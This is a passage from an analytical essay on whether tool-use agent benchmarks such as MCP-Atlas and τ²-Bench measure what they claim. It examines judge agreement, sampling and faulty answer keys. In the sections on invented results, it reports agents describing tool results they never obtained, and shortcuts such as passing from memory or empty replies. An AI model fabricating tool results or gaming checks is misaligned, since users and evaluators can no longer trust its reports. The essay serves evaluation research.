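| Deciding whether to use a tool | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Finding the right tool | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Filling in parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordering calls that depend on each other | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recovering from errors | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
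| Changing data safely | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Asking the user | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Knowing when to stop | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Reporting faithfully | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Economy with calls | No | No | No | No | No |

All five benchmarks require correct parameters and a sensible order, so those two are the closest thing to an agreed core. Asking the user is central to τ²-Bench and absent from three of the others. Barres and Dong found that agents performed significantly worse when they had to guide a user who also had tools than when they worked alone. This is some evidence that an agent's skill at the parts a benchmark includes may not carry over to the parts it leaves out.

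"Changing data safely" slightly overstates what the state checks test. A script that confirms the right row is in a database won't detect that the agent deleted another table unless its author included a check for that.

No benchmark in the table penalizes wasted calls. This omission may not distort rankings much, because successful runs in MCPMark tended to make fewer, better-targeted calls, but it still matters to anyone paying for the calls.

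Each team's view of the construct also shows in the table comparing its benchmark with rivals. Li and colleagues' table includes columns for real software, checks on the resulting state and vague, realistic requests, and Toolathlon has a tick in every column. Bandi and colleagues' table includes columns for distractors, multi-server tasks and real servers, and MCP-Atlas has a tick in every column. Neither table has a column for talking to the user. Li and colleagues don't give MCP-Atlas a tick for vague requests, but Bandi and colleagues give it one for natural language. These tables are about as close as the field comes to defining tool use, and each team drew up its own after deciding what to build.

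### What MCP-Atlas leaves out

The largest gap is that the tasks only have agents read data. Bandi and colleagues excluded creating records, sending messages and modifying files, because the servers are live and one agent's changes would spoil the next agent's test. They call tasks that change data important and hope to add them in artificial environments. Until then, the score doesn't measure whether an agent can make changes correctly, such as sending an email to the right person.

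The user makes one request, in English, and sends no further messages. Task authors also had to ensure that each request had a single correct answer, so an agent rarely has reason to ask what the user meant. Toolathlon also has only one user turn, but its requests are deliberately vague. For instance, an agent filling in a recruitment page must work out the format from the existing entries. This tests whether the agent can infer what a user wants, but not whether it asks for clarification when it should.

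Another rule in the checklist, which has received less attention, is that the correct answer must not change over time. This makes marking practical, but people often want live tools because answers change. A request for tomorrow's weather or a current share price would break the rule. An agent can still call the weather server for a past date, which exercises many of the same skills, but it never has to judge whether a result is up to date. Li and colleagues kept some changing answers in Toolathlon, such as Nvidia's current shareholders, by having the checking script fetch the latest information.

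The checklist also requires that no task can be completed from the model's memory alone. An agent therefore loses marks for failing to use its tools, but never for using them needlessly, such as searching the web for the answer to simple arithmetic. Failing to use tools was common in January, when "no tools called" accounted for 36% of failures on average.

MCP-Atlas also gives the agent a pre-selected list of 10 to 25 tools that always includes all the necessary ones. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) argues that small sets of servers miss the large, changing collections that agents face in practice, and tests agents on a large toolset instead. Li and colleagues' design suggests a partial defence of this pre-selection. They also select fewer than ten servers for each task, but they load every tool those servers offer, as mainstream agent software does. A person who sets up an agent normally chooses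 its servers, but nobody picks out in advance the tools that the next request will need. MCP-Atlas also doesn't show whether an agent would admit that it lacked the right tool, because the agent always has the tools it needs.

Wasted calls carry no penalty up to a limit of 100 per task. Bandi and colleagues concede that agents could "brute-force" their way to the right tool, and they suggest limiting calls and time in a later version.

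Restricting the tasks to fixed answers and unchanged servers makes it possible to test many models on the same 1,000 tasks. Toolathlon and MCPMark, which allow changes, have fewer than 250 tasks between them. But the restrictions also make the pass rate harder to interpret. On the domain reading, it underrepresents the construct unless tool use is defined as looking things up. On the trait reading, the gaps might be harmless, but Bandi and colleagues would need evidence that agents good at looking things up are also good at changing them.

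### Where the tasks and servers came from

A domain needs a sampling plan as well as a boundary. Wallach and colleagues ask testers to specify the population a concept covers and how they select cases from it, because the results can't otherwise be expected to hold beyond the cases observed. For MCP-Atlas, the population might be all requests people make of tool-using agents, or all requests someone could make of the available servers, and these would give very different samples.

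Bandi and colleagues chose servers that had stable, well-documented software, covered a range of functions, suited multi-step work and each offered several related tools. The related tools are meant to serve as distractors. Choosing stable, well-documented servers makes the test dependable, but it also excludes the badly documented servers that might trouble an agent most, so claims about performance on unfamiliar servers need separate evidence.

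At first, task authors chose servers freely. As the collection grew, Scale AI assigned them servers from underused categories, and they had to write requests that would naturally call for at least one of these. This kept web searches from dominating the collection, but as a result, a server's share of the tasks reflects quotas and authors' preferences more than users' needs.

The resulting counts are uneven. Oxylabs, a service for extracting web pages, is needed in 155 tasks, and Context7, which supplies programming documentation, in 4. The American national parks server appears in 85 tasks and the Metropolitan Museum of Art in 66, compared with 48 for the workplace chat service Slack and 40 for Google Workspace, which includes email and calendars. (Bandi and colleagues attribute these counts to 500 tasks in one place and 1,000 in another. The counts add up to 2,548, which would be about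 5.1 servers per task for 500 tasks and 2.5 for 1,000, so the larger number is more plausible.) Museum catalogues may test the same skills as office calendars, in which case the imbalance does no harm on the trait reading. But it is hard to defend as a picture of the work people give to agents.

How much the mix matters depends on whose figures one believes. In January, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 71.5% of analytics tasks but only 55.8% of coding tasks. A company could expect it to pass about 70% of requests split evenly between search and analytics, but about 57% of those split evenly between finance and coding. Yet all nine models in that comparison ranked in the same order in all five task groups, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 Pro, which were within a point of each other overall. That consistency would support the trait reading, but groups of roughly 120 to 320 tasks would normally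 produce more variation in the rankings. Opus 4.5's group rates also average 63.9% when weighted by the stated group sizes, compared with a reported total of 62.3%. Tasks that count towards more than one group could explain the mismatch, but the figures need some explanation before anyone relies on them.

MCPMark's results look much less uniform. The table shows average pass rates over four runs for two models that finished close together.

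| Server (number of tasks) | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database (21) | 58.3% | 53.6% |
| Files (30) | 50.8% | 27.5% |
| Web browser (25) | 35.0% | 26.0% |
| GitHub (23) | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| Notion (28) | 2.7% | 21.4% |
| **All tasks** | **31.7%** | **28.2%** |

Grok 4 leads overall, but Claude Sonnet 4 would win by about 19% to 8% on GitHub and Notion tasks alone, so the choice of servers determines which of the two appears more competent. However, groups of 20 to 30 tasks are small, and Grok 4's 2.7% on Notion may come from a quirk in how it handled Notion's tools.

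MCPMark also made its tasks harder on purpose. A person and an AI agent repeatedly revised each task together, for instance by removing helpful instructions or adding steps. The pass rate therefore depends partly on how hard they made the tasks, and Grok 4's 31.7% doesn't measure the share of ordinary work it could do. The same caution applies to MCP-Atlas, which aimed for three to six calls per task whether or not most real requests need that many.

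### How unusual is this?

Undefined and disputed constructs are common in AI evaluation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, selected from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Keyword filtering and a language model screened out most of the papers. A team of 29 experts read the rest, chose the 445, and answered 21 questions about each one.

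Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the papers gave an uncontested definition. Of the phenomena measured, 61.2% combined several abilities, as tool use probably does, and they advise measuring those abilities separately.

Some 12.3% of the papers relied entirely on conveniently available data, and another 27.0% did so in part. Random sampling from a defined set of possible tasks was used at least partly in 17.1%. Just over half (55.2%) used targeted sampling at least partly, meaning that the builders defined a range of tasks and chose from it deliberately. MCP-Atlas probably belongs in this group. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

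These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops in 2024, before the MCP benchmarks appeared, and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark builders should define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, sample representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for models that have seen the test, use statistics, analyse errors and argue explicitly for validity. MCP-Atlas does fairly well on these. Its tasks are new, half of them are private, its leaderboard shows error margins, and its paper analyses failures at length. But it does poorly at defining the phenomenon, and that makes several of the other recommendations harder to assess, because one can't tell whether a sample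 is representative without knowing what it should represent.

Coding benchmarks offer a more recent parallel. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined nine benchmarks from the launch reports for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. One had too little documentation to analyse for constructs. Of the remaining eight, only two came with an explicit statement of what they measure, so Berndt and colleagues had to infer it for the other six. Seven of the eight reported a pass rate. They argue that an agent whose code passes tests may still be poor at understanding requirements, designing systems or reviewing other people's work, and that a score for "software engineering capability" would hide this.

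Their evidence is thinner than Bean and colleagues'. One author read the papers and chose the labels, with help from a language model, and they stress that they identified threats to validity without showing that any benchmark is invalid. Still, the label they inferred for the construct of Terminal-Bench, in which agents work by typing commands, is useful. They called it "CLI use capability" (CLI stands for command-line interface), which is narrower than "coding capability" and much easier to defend.

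### A name MCP-Atlas could defend

A narrow test is fine if its name is equally narrow. Bean and colleagues make this point about GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. They consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, and have doubts only when people treat the result as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

A defensible name for MCP-Atlas would be "multi-tool look-up success". This might be defined as the share of one-off English requests with fixed answers for which an agent uses a supplied set of MCP tools to look up and combine facts, then reports at least three-quarters of those required. "Combine" has to include calculation, because many tasks use a calculator or run code. Under this definition, the absence of emails and follow-up questions is no longer a gap. The national park tasks would still need justifying, since look-up work has its own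 proper mix of subjects, but that is a smaller problem.

A leaderboard shows a model, a percentage and a title, so someone choosing an agent to manage bookings could reasonably take "tool-use competency" to include making them. Scale AI could object that every test name abbreviates and that the paper gives the restrictions, but readers don't normally see the paper along with the score. A defender of the trait reading has a better objection to the narrower name, which is that looking things up may draw on the same ability as booking, editing and sending. In that case the broad name is correct and only the evidence is missing. The people who use the broad name should provide that evidence, and they could begin by giving the same agents matched tasks that differ only in whether they read data or change it.

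The narrower definition still requires the agent to look up the facts with the tools, but the rubric checks only that the facts appear in the answer.

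## Does a passing answer show that the agent used the tools well?

An agent can pass a task in MCP-Atlas without calling a tool if its answer contains enough of the required facts. It can also make every call correctly and still fail because of how it writes up the results. Response-process evidence, one of the five kinds of evidence in the *Standards*, would show how often either happens.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) define task validity as the condition that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the capability under test. Shortcuts violate the "only if" part, and faulty tasks violate the "if" part. They also require outcome validity, meaning that a positive verdict reliably indicates success. They applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on these conditions, to ten widely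 used agent benchmarks before MCP-Atlas existed. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. Taken literally, "if and only if" is too strict for a multi-step task, because an agent with excellent tool skills might still fail by reading or writing badly. The condition is more useful as a reminder to check both for agents that pass without the capability and for agents that fail despite having it.

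### How the score and the skill can come apart

The advertising task has two claims about a published paper and three about private campaign data, and it shows how vulnerable a claims rubric is to each kind of mismatch.

| What happens | Example in the advertising task | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recalls facts | It knows the paper's abstract from its training | Up to two claims out of five, so a fail |
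| The agent guesses | It names a plausible start date and locality | Hardly ever enough |
| The agent invents a tool result | It describes a campaign it never looked up | A fail, unless the invention happens to be true |
| The agent does nothing | It sends an empty reply | No marks |
| The agent finds everything but reports too little | It mentions one of the three tied campaigns | Possibly a fail |
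| A tool breaks | Notion doesn't respond | Probably a fail |
| The answer key is wrong | A claim gives the wrong date | Lost marks for a correct answer |

Broken tools can greatly lower an agent's score. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, and lowered one leading agent's measured performance on them by 28 points.

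For MCP-Atlas, the most worrying shortcut is probably recall. Bandi and colleagues require that a model can't solve a task from memory alone, but newer models may know more than the ones they tested. The requirement also applies to the whole task, while an answer passes with three-quarters of the facts. On a four-claim task, an agent could recall three public facts, skip the search for the fourth and pass. Wikipedia is a required server in 99 tasks, and arXiv and Open Library in 68 each, so many tasks include facts that a model might have seen in training. A model is much less likely to recall facts stored only in a private Notion or Airtable workspace, at least until it trains on the published tasks.

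### An agent that does nothing

An empty reply scores zero in MCP-Atlas because every task has facts to report. State checks are more vulnerable, as the unprocessed returns in τ²-Bench showed. Its predecessor, τ-bench, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

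Several newer models also scored below the empty agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports airline results for 14 models on 50 tasks, all using the same general-purpose agent software. GPT-5 passed 30% at medium reasoning effort, o3 passed 20% and DeepSeek R1 passed 10%. These agents presumably failed some of the refusal tasks by wrongly making changes. They aren't necessarily worse than nothing at airline work, because they may also have completed bookings, which an empty reply can't do. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, or 27 tasks, against 19 for the empty agent, so at least eight of its passes required it to do something. The other 19 might reflect good judgement about policy or mere inaction, since both would count as passes.

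The scoring rule that allows this still seems to be in place. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release of τ²-Bench changed some airline tasks but still scored them on the final database and the facts given to the customer. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), published in November, uses the same rule for 50 airline cases and gives no weight to compliance with company policy.

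Others have fixed different faults. The announcement of τ³-bench, the latest extension of Barres and Dong's benchmark, mentions wrong expected actions, ambiguous tasks and tighter criteria, but not empty replies. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a page on a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks, lists faulty answer keys and unclear instructions among the reasons for excluding the other 24. The empty agent's score may no longer be exactly 38%, because the edits could have changed how many tasks expect no action, and an empty reply fails wherever the customer needs a particular fact. But a benchmark that uses this rule should publish that score alongside those of the other agents.

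### An agent that invents its results

An invented result is harder to spot than an empty reply because it looks like a normal answer. Gurram studied this by re-scoring 33,583 trajectories from 13 agents with the validator that checks tools, inputs, final state and answer. The older scoring method was a crude text match that accepted an answer if the opening of the stored reference appeared near the start of the answer, or if the answer contained one of the reference's first few longer words. The references were descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so an answer could pass just by mentioning Mumbai.

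The table compares both methods on the same trajectories, 306 for each model except o3-mini, which has 35. The middle column counts answers whose values passed the validator's answer check, regardless of how the agent obtained them.

| Model | Text match | Answer values correct | Full validator | Invented results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 80.0% | 77.1% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2% | 77.5% | 69.3% | 8.2% |
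| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.2% | 68.6% | 66.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60.8% | 62.1% | 56.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.3% | 52.9% | 47.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.6% | 35.3% | 32.7% | 12.1% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 63.4% | 7.5% | 5.6% | 51.0% |

Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 94% of these trajectories. It usually wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same piece of text, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. It made up a result in about half of its trajectories. The text match still ranked it in the middle of the group. The two methods' rankings are almost unrelated, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.14.

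Gurram emphasises the fall from 63.4% to 5.6%, but most of it comes from checking the answer against real values, which lowers the score to 7.5%. Also checking the tools, inputs and state lowers it by only another 1.9 points. This extra step lowers the other models' scores by between 2.3 and 8.2 points and doesn't change the ranking of the seven models. That is fairly good news for MCP-Atlas, whose claims are real facts rather than descriptions of the task, although checking answers against real values can still credit an agent for a faulty process.

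People can also be fooled when they see only a description of the task. Three annotators labelled 100 trajectories and mostly agreed with one another. The validator could score 85 of these and disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. When Gurram compared those 18 with the recalculated tool results, the validator was right in 16, the annotators were right in none, and two were ambiguous. In eight of them, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

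### What happens when a call goes wrong

On Borsboom's causal view of validity, a tool-use score should fall when tool use gets worse. Gurram tested this by changing one input in an agent's first call before the tool ran. A request about London might become one about Manchester, or a date might move by 180 days. The new input was valid, so the tool returned an ordinary result for the wrong request. The agent could recover only by noticing the mismatch and repeating the call.

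Each altered run had a matching normal run by the same model on the same task, which gave 1,085 pairs across seven models. Under the validator, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% in the normal runs to 74.5% in the altered runs, or 22.0 points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). Under a majority vote of three language-model judges, it rose only 2.5 points (−0.2 to 5.6), from 67.2% to 69.7%. Under the text match, it fell 3.2 points. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none of its calls failed the format check, the share rose 44.7 points under the validator and 9.6 under the judges.

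The validator's built-in advantage explains little of the difference. It fails any run in which the agent never corrects the altered input. Of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, 157 failed for this reason, but 135 of those also had wrong values in the answer. The judges could compare the answers only with the task descriptions, so they couldn't know the right temperature for London. A judge with a proper list of claims would probably notice far more of these errors. Nobody seems to have tried the experiment on MCP-Atlas, where it would directly test whether the pass rate changes with the quality of the calls.

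The experiment also shows that an agent can look robust because it rarely uses its tools. The altered input raised the error rate of Gemini-2.0-Flash by just 0.6 points, because the model usually made no tool call that could be altered.

Across all 13 agents, the share of trajectories in which the agent reported tool results when no call had run ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These shares are lower bounds, because the detection rule missed about a third of the answers that a language-model judge flagged. They also depend heavily on the harness, which let agents answer before their calls had run and didn't show them which inputs each tool required. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of trajectories under this harness, but in 93.5% when it used its standard function-calling interface. Showing GPT-4o-mini the required inputs raised its accuracy on normal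 runs from 28.2% to 54.5%.

The tools were also simulated, but that may matter less, because in a pilot with four OpenAI models and a different set of tasks, invented results were about as common with real tools (11.6%) as with simulated ones (13.8%). A bigger concern is that Gurram developed the validator's rules while looking at some of the same data. All 13 models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The fabrication rates are therefore weak evidence of how often current agents invent results in MCP-Atlas, which gives agents full descriptions of the required inputs.

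### Two diagnoses of the failures

Bandi and colleagues examined trajectories, but only those that failed. In both versions of their paper, a language model compared each failed trajectory with the reference and classified its main fault. In the January version, "tool usage" was the largest category, with 56.7% of failures. In the May version, 63.3% of about 6,900 failures were "cognitive", which includes stopping early, misreading a result and combining correct results wrongly.

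The apparent reversal comes from comparing two versions that used different categories. The table combines the three January categories outside tool usage to make the versions roughly comparable. The last three rows are calculated from the published figures.

| | January | May |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 13 | 20 |
| Failures in calling tools | 56.7% | 36.7% |
| Failures with no tool call at all | 36.0% | 10.5% |
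| Other failures (understanding, reasoning, final answer) | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Tool-calling share of failures with at least one call | 32% | 29% |
| Tool-calling failures as a share of all tasks | about 40% | about 13% |
| Other failures as a share of all tasks | about 28% | about 22% |

Almost all of the change comes from agents that never called a tool. Among failures with at least one call, tool-calling faults made up about a third in January and slightly less in May. Other faults fell from about 28% of tasks to about 22%, and their share of failures grew only because tool-calling faults fell much faster. The two papers therefore don't show that agents became better at using tools but worse at reasoning.

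The figures can't show why missing calls became less common, because the models and the testing conditions both changed. The January and May failure categories also correspond only roughly. January's "missing tool calls", 6.5% of failures, might count as early stopping in May. The January paper presents GLM 4.5's failure on the advertising task as a wrong choice of tool, but the model also gave up while the right tool was still available, so early stopping would fit just as well. In a January check of 100 failures, the category assigned by the language model matched the majority choice of three human annotators 78% of the time.

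The January table is also oddly regular. The share of tool-usage failures rises at every step from the best of the 13 models to the worst, often by only one or two points. With several hundred failures per model, chance should have put a few models out of order. The broad split may still be right, but the table's small differences between models don't deserve much trust.

OpenAI's o3 Pro stands out in the May results because it made no tool call in 40.1% of its failures, or about 223 of the 1,000 tasks. If it called a tool in every task it passed, it passed 445 of the 777 tasks in which it used tools, or 57%. A pass rate of 57% on all tasks would have moved it from 19th to 16th of 20. Ignoring the tools a task requires is poor tool use on almost any definition. But if the model did so because it worked poorly with the harness, as Qwen2.5-14B did, its low score would partly reflect something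 other than competency at tool use. The published counts are compatible with either explanation.

These diagnoses cover only failed answers. An agent that answers from memory is counted under "no tool use" if it gets the facts wrong, but passes if it gets them right. Scale AI could close part of this gap by using its existing records to publish the share of passing answers that involved no tool call.

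### Do stopping and synthesis count as tool use?

If the 63.3% of failures in the cognitive family are not tool-use failures, then a modern agent's pass rate depends mostly on something other than tool use. The case for counting them as tool-use failures is that using a tool involves more than calling it. An agent has to decide after each result whether it knows enough, and stopping early is a wrong decision about the next call. It also has to read the result correctly, just as a nurse who takes a patient's temperature properly but reads 39 as 36 hasn't used the thermometer well.

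Many of the mistakes that make an agent fail also occur when there are no tools. An agent that averages the wrong column would probably do the same if the user had pasted the table into the request. Two agents that find and call tools equally well could therefore get different pass rates because one reads tables better. Training the lower-scoring agent on tool calls would then be wasted effort.

Early stopping more clearly belongs to the construct than faulty synthesis does, at least when another call would have supplied the missing fact. Misreading a tool's output falls somewhere between the two, since tool outputs often have formats that ordinary documents lack. An experiment could decide whether a particular mistake belongs. If the agent still makes the mistake when it is given the right results without having to call any tools, finding and calling tools can't have been the whole problem.

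### The missing control runs

Two extra runs of the same tasks would separate most of these explanations. In one, the agent gets the request but no tools, and is told to answer as well as it can. In the other, it gets the request and the correct tool outputs, and only has to write the answer. Bandi and colleagues report neither run. Comparing both with the normal run, task by task, would give patterns like these.

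| No tools | Normal run | Outputs supplied | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The task can't distinguish looking up from remembering |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | The tools supplied what the agent lacked |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | The agent failed to find the facts |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | The agent reads or writes badly, or the task or marking is faulty |

A pass without tools would show that the task is poor evidence of whether the agent uses tools well, though the agent may still have used them in the normal run to look up a fact it already knew. Supplying the tool outputs removes some of the agent's planning. An agent given only the three relevant results doesn't have to pick them out from irrelevant ones, so this run would tend to overstate how well it reads results in practice. Adding outputs from a few distractor tools would make the comparison fairer.

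The τ³-bench extension of Barres and Dong's benchmark includes a test close to the supplied-outputs run. Its banking tasks require an agent to search 698 company documents and then act on what it finds. GPT-5.2 passed about 25% of them normally and 40% when given the exact documents it needed, so searching was only part of its difficulty. Because the agent still had to make the changes itself, the 60% of tasks it failed even with those documents include mistakes in calling tools as well as in understanding the documents.

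Other researchers could run both controls on the public half of MCP-Atlas without waiting for Scale AI. Its 500 tasks come with their claims and reference trajectories, which include enough of the returned evidence to solve each task, and neither control needs a live server.

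## How often is the verdict on an answer wrong?

A claims rubric can fail a good answer or pass a bad one for two reasons. The claim list may be wrong or ambiguous, in which case even a flawless judge gives the wrong verdict, or the judge may misread a claim or the answer. A wrong claim affects every agent on every run, and human graders who use the same list will repeat the mistake. A judge's errors vary more and may depend on how an agent writes.

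Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a faulty answer key in τ²-Bench, where software did the marking. A customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost in total. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, so the agent reported $708. It made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the expected state. It failed because the software checked its answer for "1628", a total that includes the flights the customer was cancelling, and a better judge using the same key would have failed it too.

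Bandi and colleagues had domain experts review each draft task in MCP-Atlas, used language models to check that the claim list was complete and matched the reference trajectory, and had people recheck a random sample. These checks should catch copying errors in the claims. They are less likely to catch a mistake such as a task author querying the wrong table, because the claims and the trajectory would still agree. In the revised paper, Bandi and colleagues concede that some noise remains in the claim lists.

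### The judge against three people

In January, Bandi and colleagues checked their judge, then Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a random sample of 100 tasks. Three people independently marked each claim with the same rubric, and the judge agreed with their majority 78% of the time. This tests only the judge's marking, not the claims themselves, since the people worked from the same claims. It also doesn't mean that 22% of passes and fails were wrong, because some disagreements may have been over half a mark, and many tasks can have one wrong mark without the verdict changing.

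The January paper doesn't report which agents wrote the answers, how often the three people agreed with one another, or whether the judge was too lenient or too harsh. The figure is also the same 78% as in its check of failure categories, which may be a coincidence.

The revised benchmark uses a newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Bandi and colleagues report no human check of its verdicts. The newer model may well be more accurate, but we can't infer its accuracy from the earlier judge's 78%.

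### What 78% agreement is worth

Two raters who mark at random will still agree quite often, especially if both give the same mark most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If there are two possible marks and both raters accept a share q of the claims, chance agreement is q² + (1 − q)². The table shows the kappa that 78% agreement would give for three values of q, ignoring half marks.

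| Claims that each rater accepts | Chance agreement | Kappa at 78% agreement | Share of claims rejected by people that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.56 | 22% |
| 65% | 54.5% | 0.52 | 31% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.14 | 73% |

In the last row, the judge misses nearly three-quarters of the errors that people find. A judge that accepted every claim without reading the answer would agree with people 85% of the time, which is more often than the real judge does.

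The last row probably doesn't describe the January study, because the best agent at the time had a mean coverage of only 78.5%. Kappa would be roughly 0.35 if all the answers had come from that agent, and about 0.56 if they had come evenly from all 13 agents, whose coverage averaged 52%. But the row matters for anyone who repeats the check now, because Muse Spark's mean coverage was already 86% in May, and on answers that good, raw agreement is very weak evidence that a judge notices mistakes.

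Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the share of claims that are met even when the judge doesn't change. Suppose a judge marks 90% of met claims and 90% of unmet claims correctly. Its kappa against the truth is 0.80 if half the claims are met, but only 0.43 if 95% are. The judge's separate accuracy rates on met and unmet claims are therefore more useful than kappa or raw agreement, and calculating them requires only a table comparing the judge's marks with people's.

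*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and related work from 2022 to 2026. Of these, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement, such as kappa, and another five reported only a percentage. The January MCP-Atlas paper also reports only a percentage, 78%.

The count of 26 is fairly secure. Caban and three language models each coded all 55 papers, and their agreement on which statistic a paper reported was 0.83 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa for several raters. They agreed much less (0.54) on whether a paper had used its statistic properly. Caban's larger claim, that 80% of the papers had a missing, unsuitable or incompletely reported statistic, depends on that second question, and the four raters' figures for that percentage ranged from 61% to 84%. About one in ten of the quotations the models gave to support their codes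 appeared nowhere in the paper.

This doesn't give the rate for the whole field, because Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, and five of them had no ratings to check. The 26 also include benchmarks that use state checks or other fixed rules. Caban argues that a fixed rule can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, which answers the objection their makers could raise that software has no second rater to disagree with. For example, a rule that looks for "Paris" in answers about the capital of France will always accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

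### Three judges, three pass rates

In the revised MCP-Atlas paper, Bandi and colleagues ran a different check, in which three language models marked the answers of all 20 agents. These are the results for the top five, with ranks in brackets.

| Agent | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge: GPT-5.4 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.2% (1st) | 79.1% (1st) | 79.6% (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% (2nd) | 75.1% (3rd) | 74.5% (5th) |
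| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.2% (3rd) | 75.8% (2nd) | 76.4% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% (4th) | 73.3% (4th) | 74.8% (4th) |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.6% (5th) | 72.8% (5th) | 75.2% (3rd) |

Each agent's highest and lowest pass rates across the three judges differed by 2.1 to 4.6 points. The Gemini judge, which produces the official scores, was the most lenient for 18 of the 20 agents, and GPT-5.4 was the harshest for 18. Most of the difference is therefore a shift that affects all agents, and the rank correlations between the judges are all at least 0.98. But agents with similar pass rates can switch ranks, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. Its second-place lead over GLM-5.1 depends partly on the choice of judge.

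These results show little sign that judges favour models from their own developer, a common worry and the reason Caban recommends panels with judges from at least two developers. Relative to the average of the other two judges, the Gemini judge's scores were about a tenth of a point higher for its own developer's agents than for the rest, and the GPT judge's were about a quarter of a point higher. The Claude judge's scores were slightly lower for Claude agents, and it gave Claude Opus 4.7 a lower score than either of the other judges did.

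Two judges can produce similar pass rates and still disagree on many tasks, though. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 791 tasks under one judge and 745 under another, so the judges disagreed on at least 46. If they had failed entirely different tasks, they would have disagreed on 464. The true number is presumably much closer to 46, but we can't work it out from pass rates alone.

Judges can also agree because the claims they were given are wrong. All three marked answers against the same claims, so if a claim has the wrong date, three careful judges will reject an answer with the right one. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the claim lists are correct.

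### Faulty answer keys in other benchmarks

Checking thousands of answer keys by hand is expensive, so some researchers have used agents instead. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported at least one major fault in 25.7% of all tasks, and in 20.6% of tasks from the 23 benchmarks of interactive agents and tool use.

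Wrong answer keys account for only part of this. A fault could also be an instruction that leaves out something essential, a missing program in the test environment, or a marking rule that rejects valid solutions. People who reviewed 56 of the auditor's major findings fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. Applying the stricter rate to all the benchmarks would lower the 25.7% to about 19%. This adjustment is rough because the reviewed findings came from just 12 prominent benchmarks. The auditor also missed 7 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed.

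MCP-Atlas was not among the 168 benchmarks, and those most like it had very different results. The auditor flagged major faults in 44 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks but in none of τ²-Bench's 114 telecom tasks. Toolathlon's count may be too high, because the auditor rates a fault by asking whether most experienced developers could produce a passing solution from the prompt alone. The auditor could therefore mistake Toolathlon's deliberate vagueness for a defect.

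Wang and colleagues also removed the flagged tasks and recalculated scores. Average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. The increase is consistent with faulty tasks having failed good solutions, but removing tasks that were merely hard would also raise scores.

### Experts against the official verdict

Vaghasiya and colleagues tested the whole marking process. Three experts read the complete record of each run, including the request, tool calls, results and final answer, and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. They spent 89 hours on 496 tasks, or about 11 minutes per task. Their verdict differed from the official one on 92 tasks (18.5%).

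| Benchmark | Agent | Tasks reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (retail) | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
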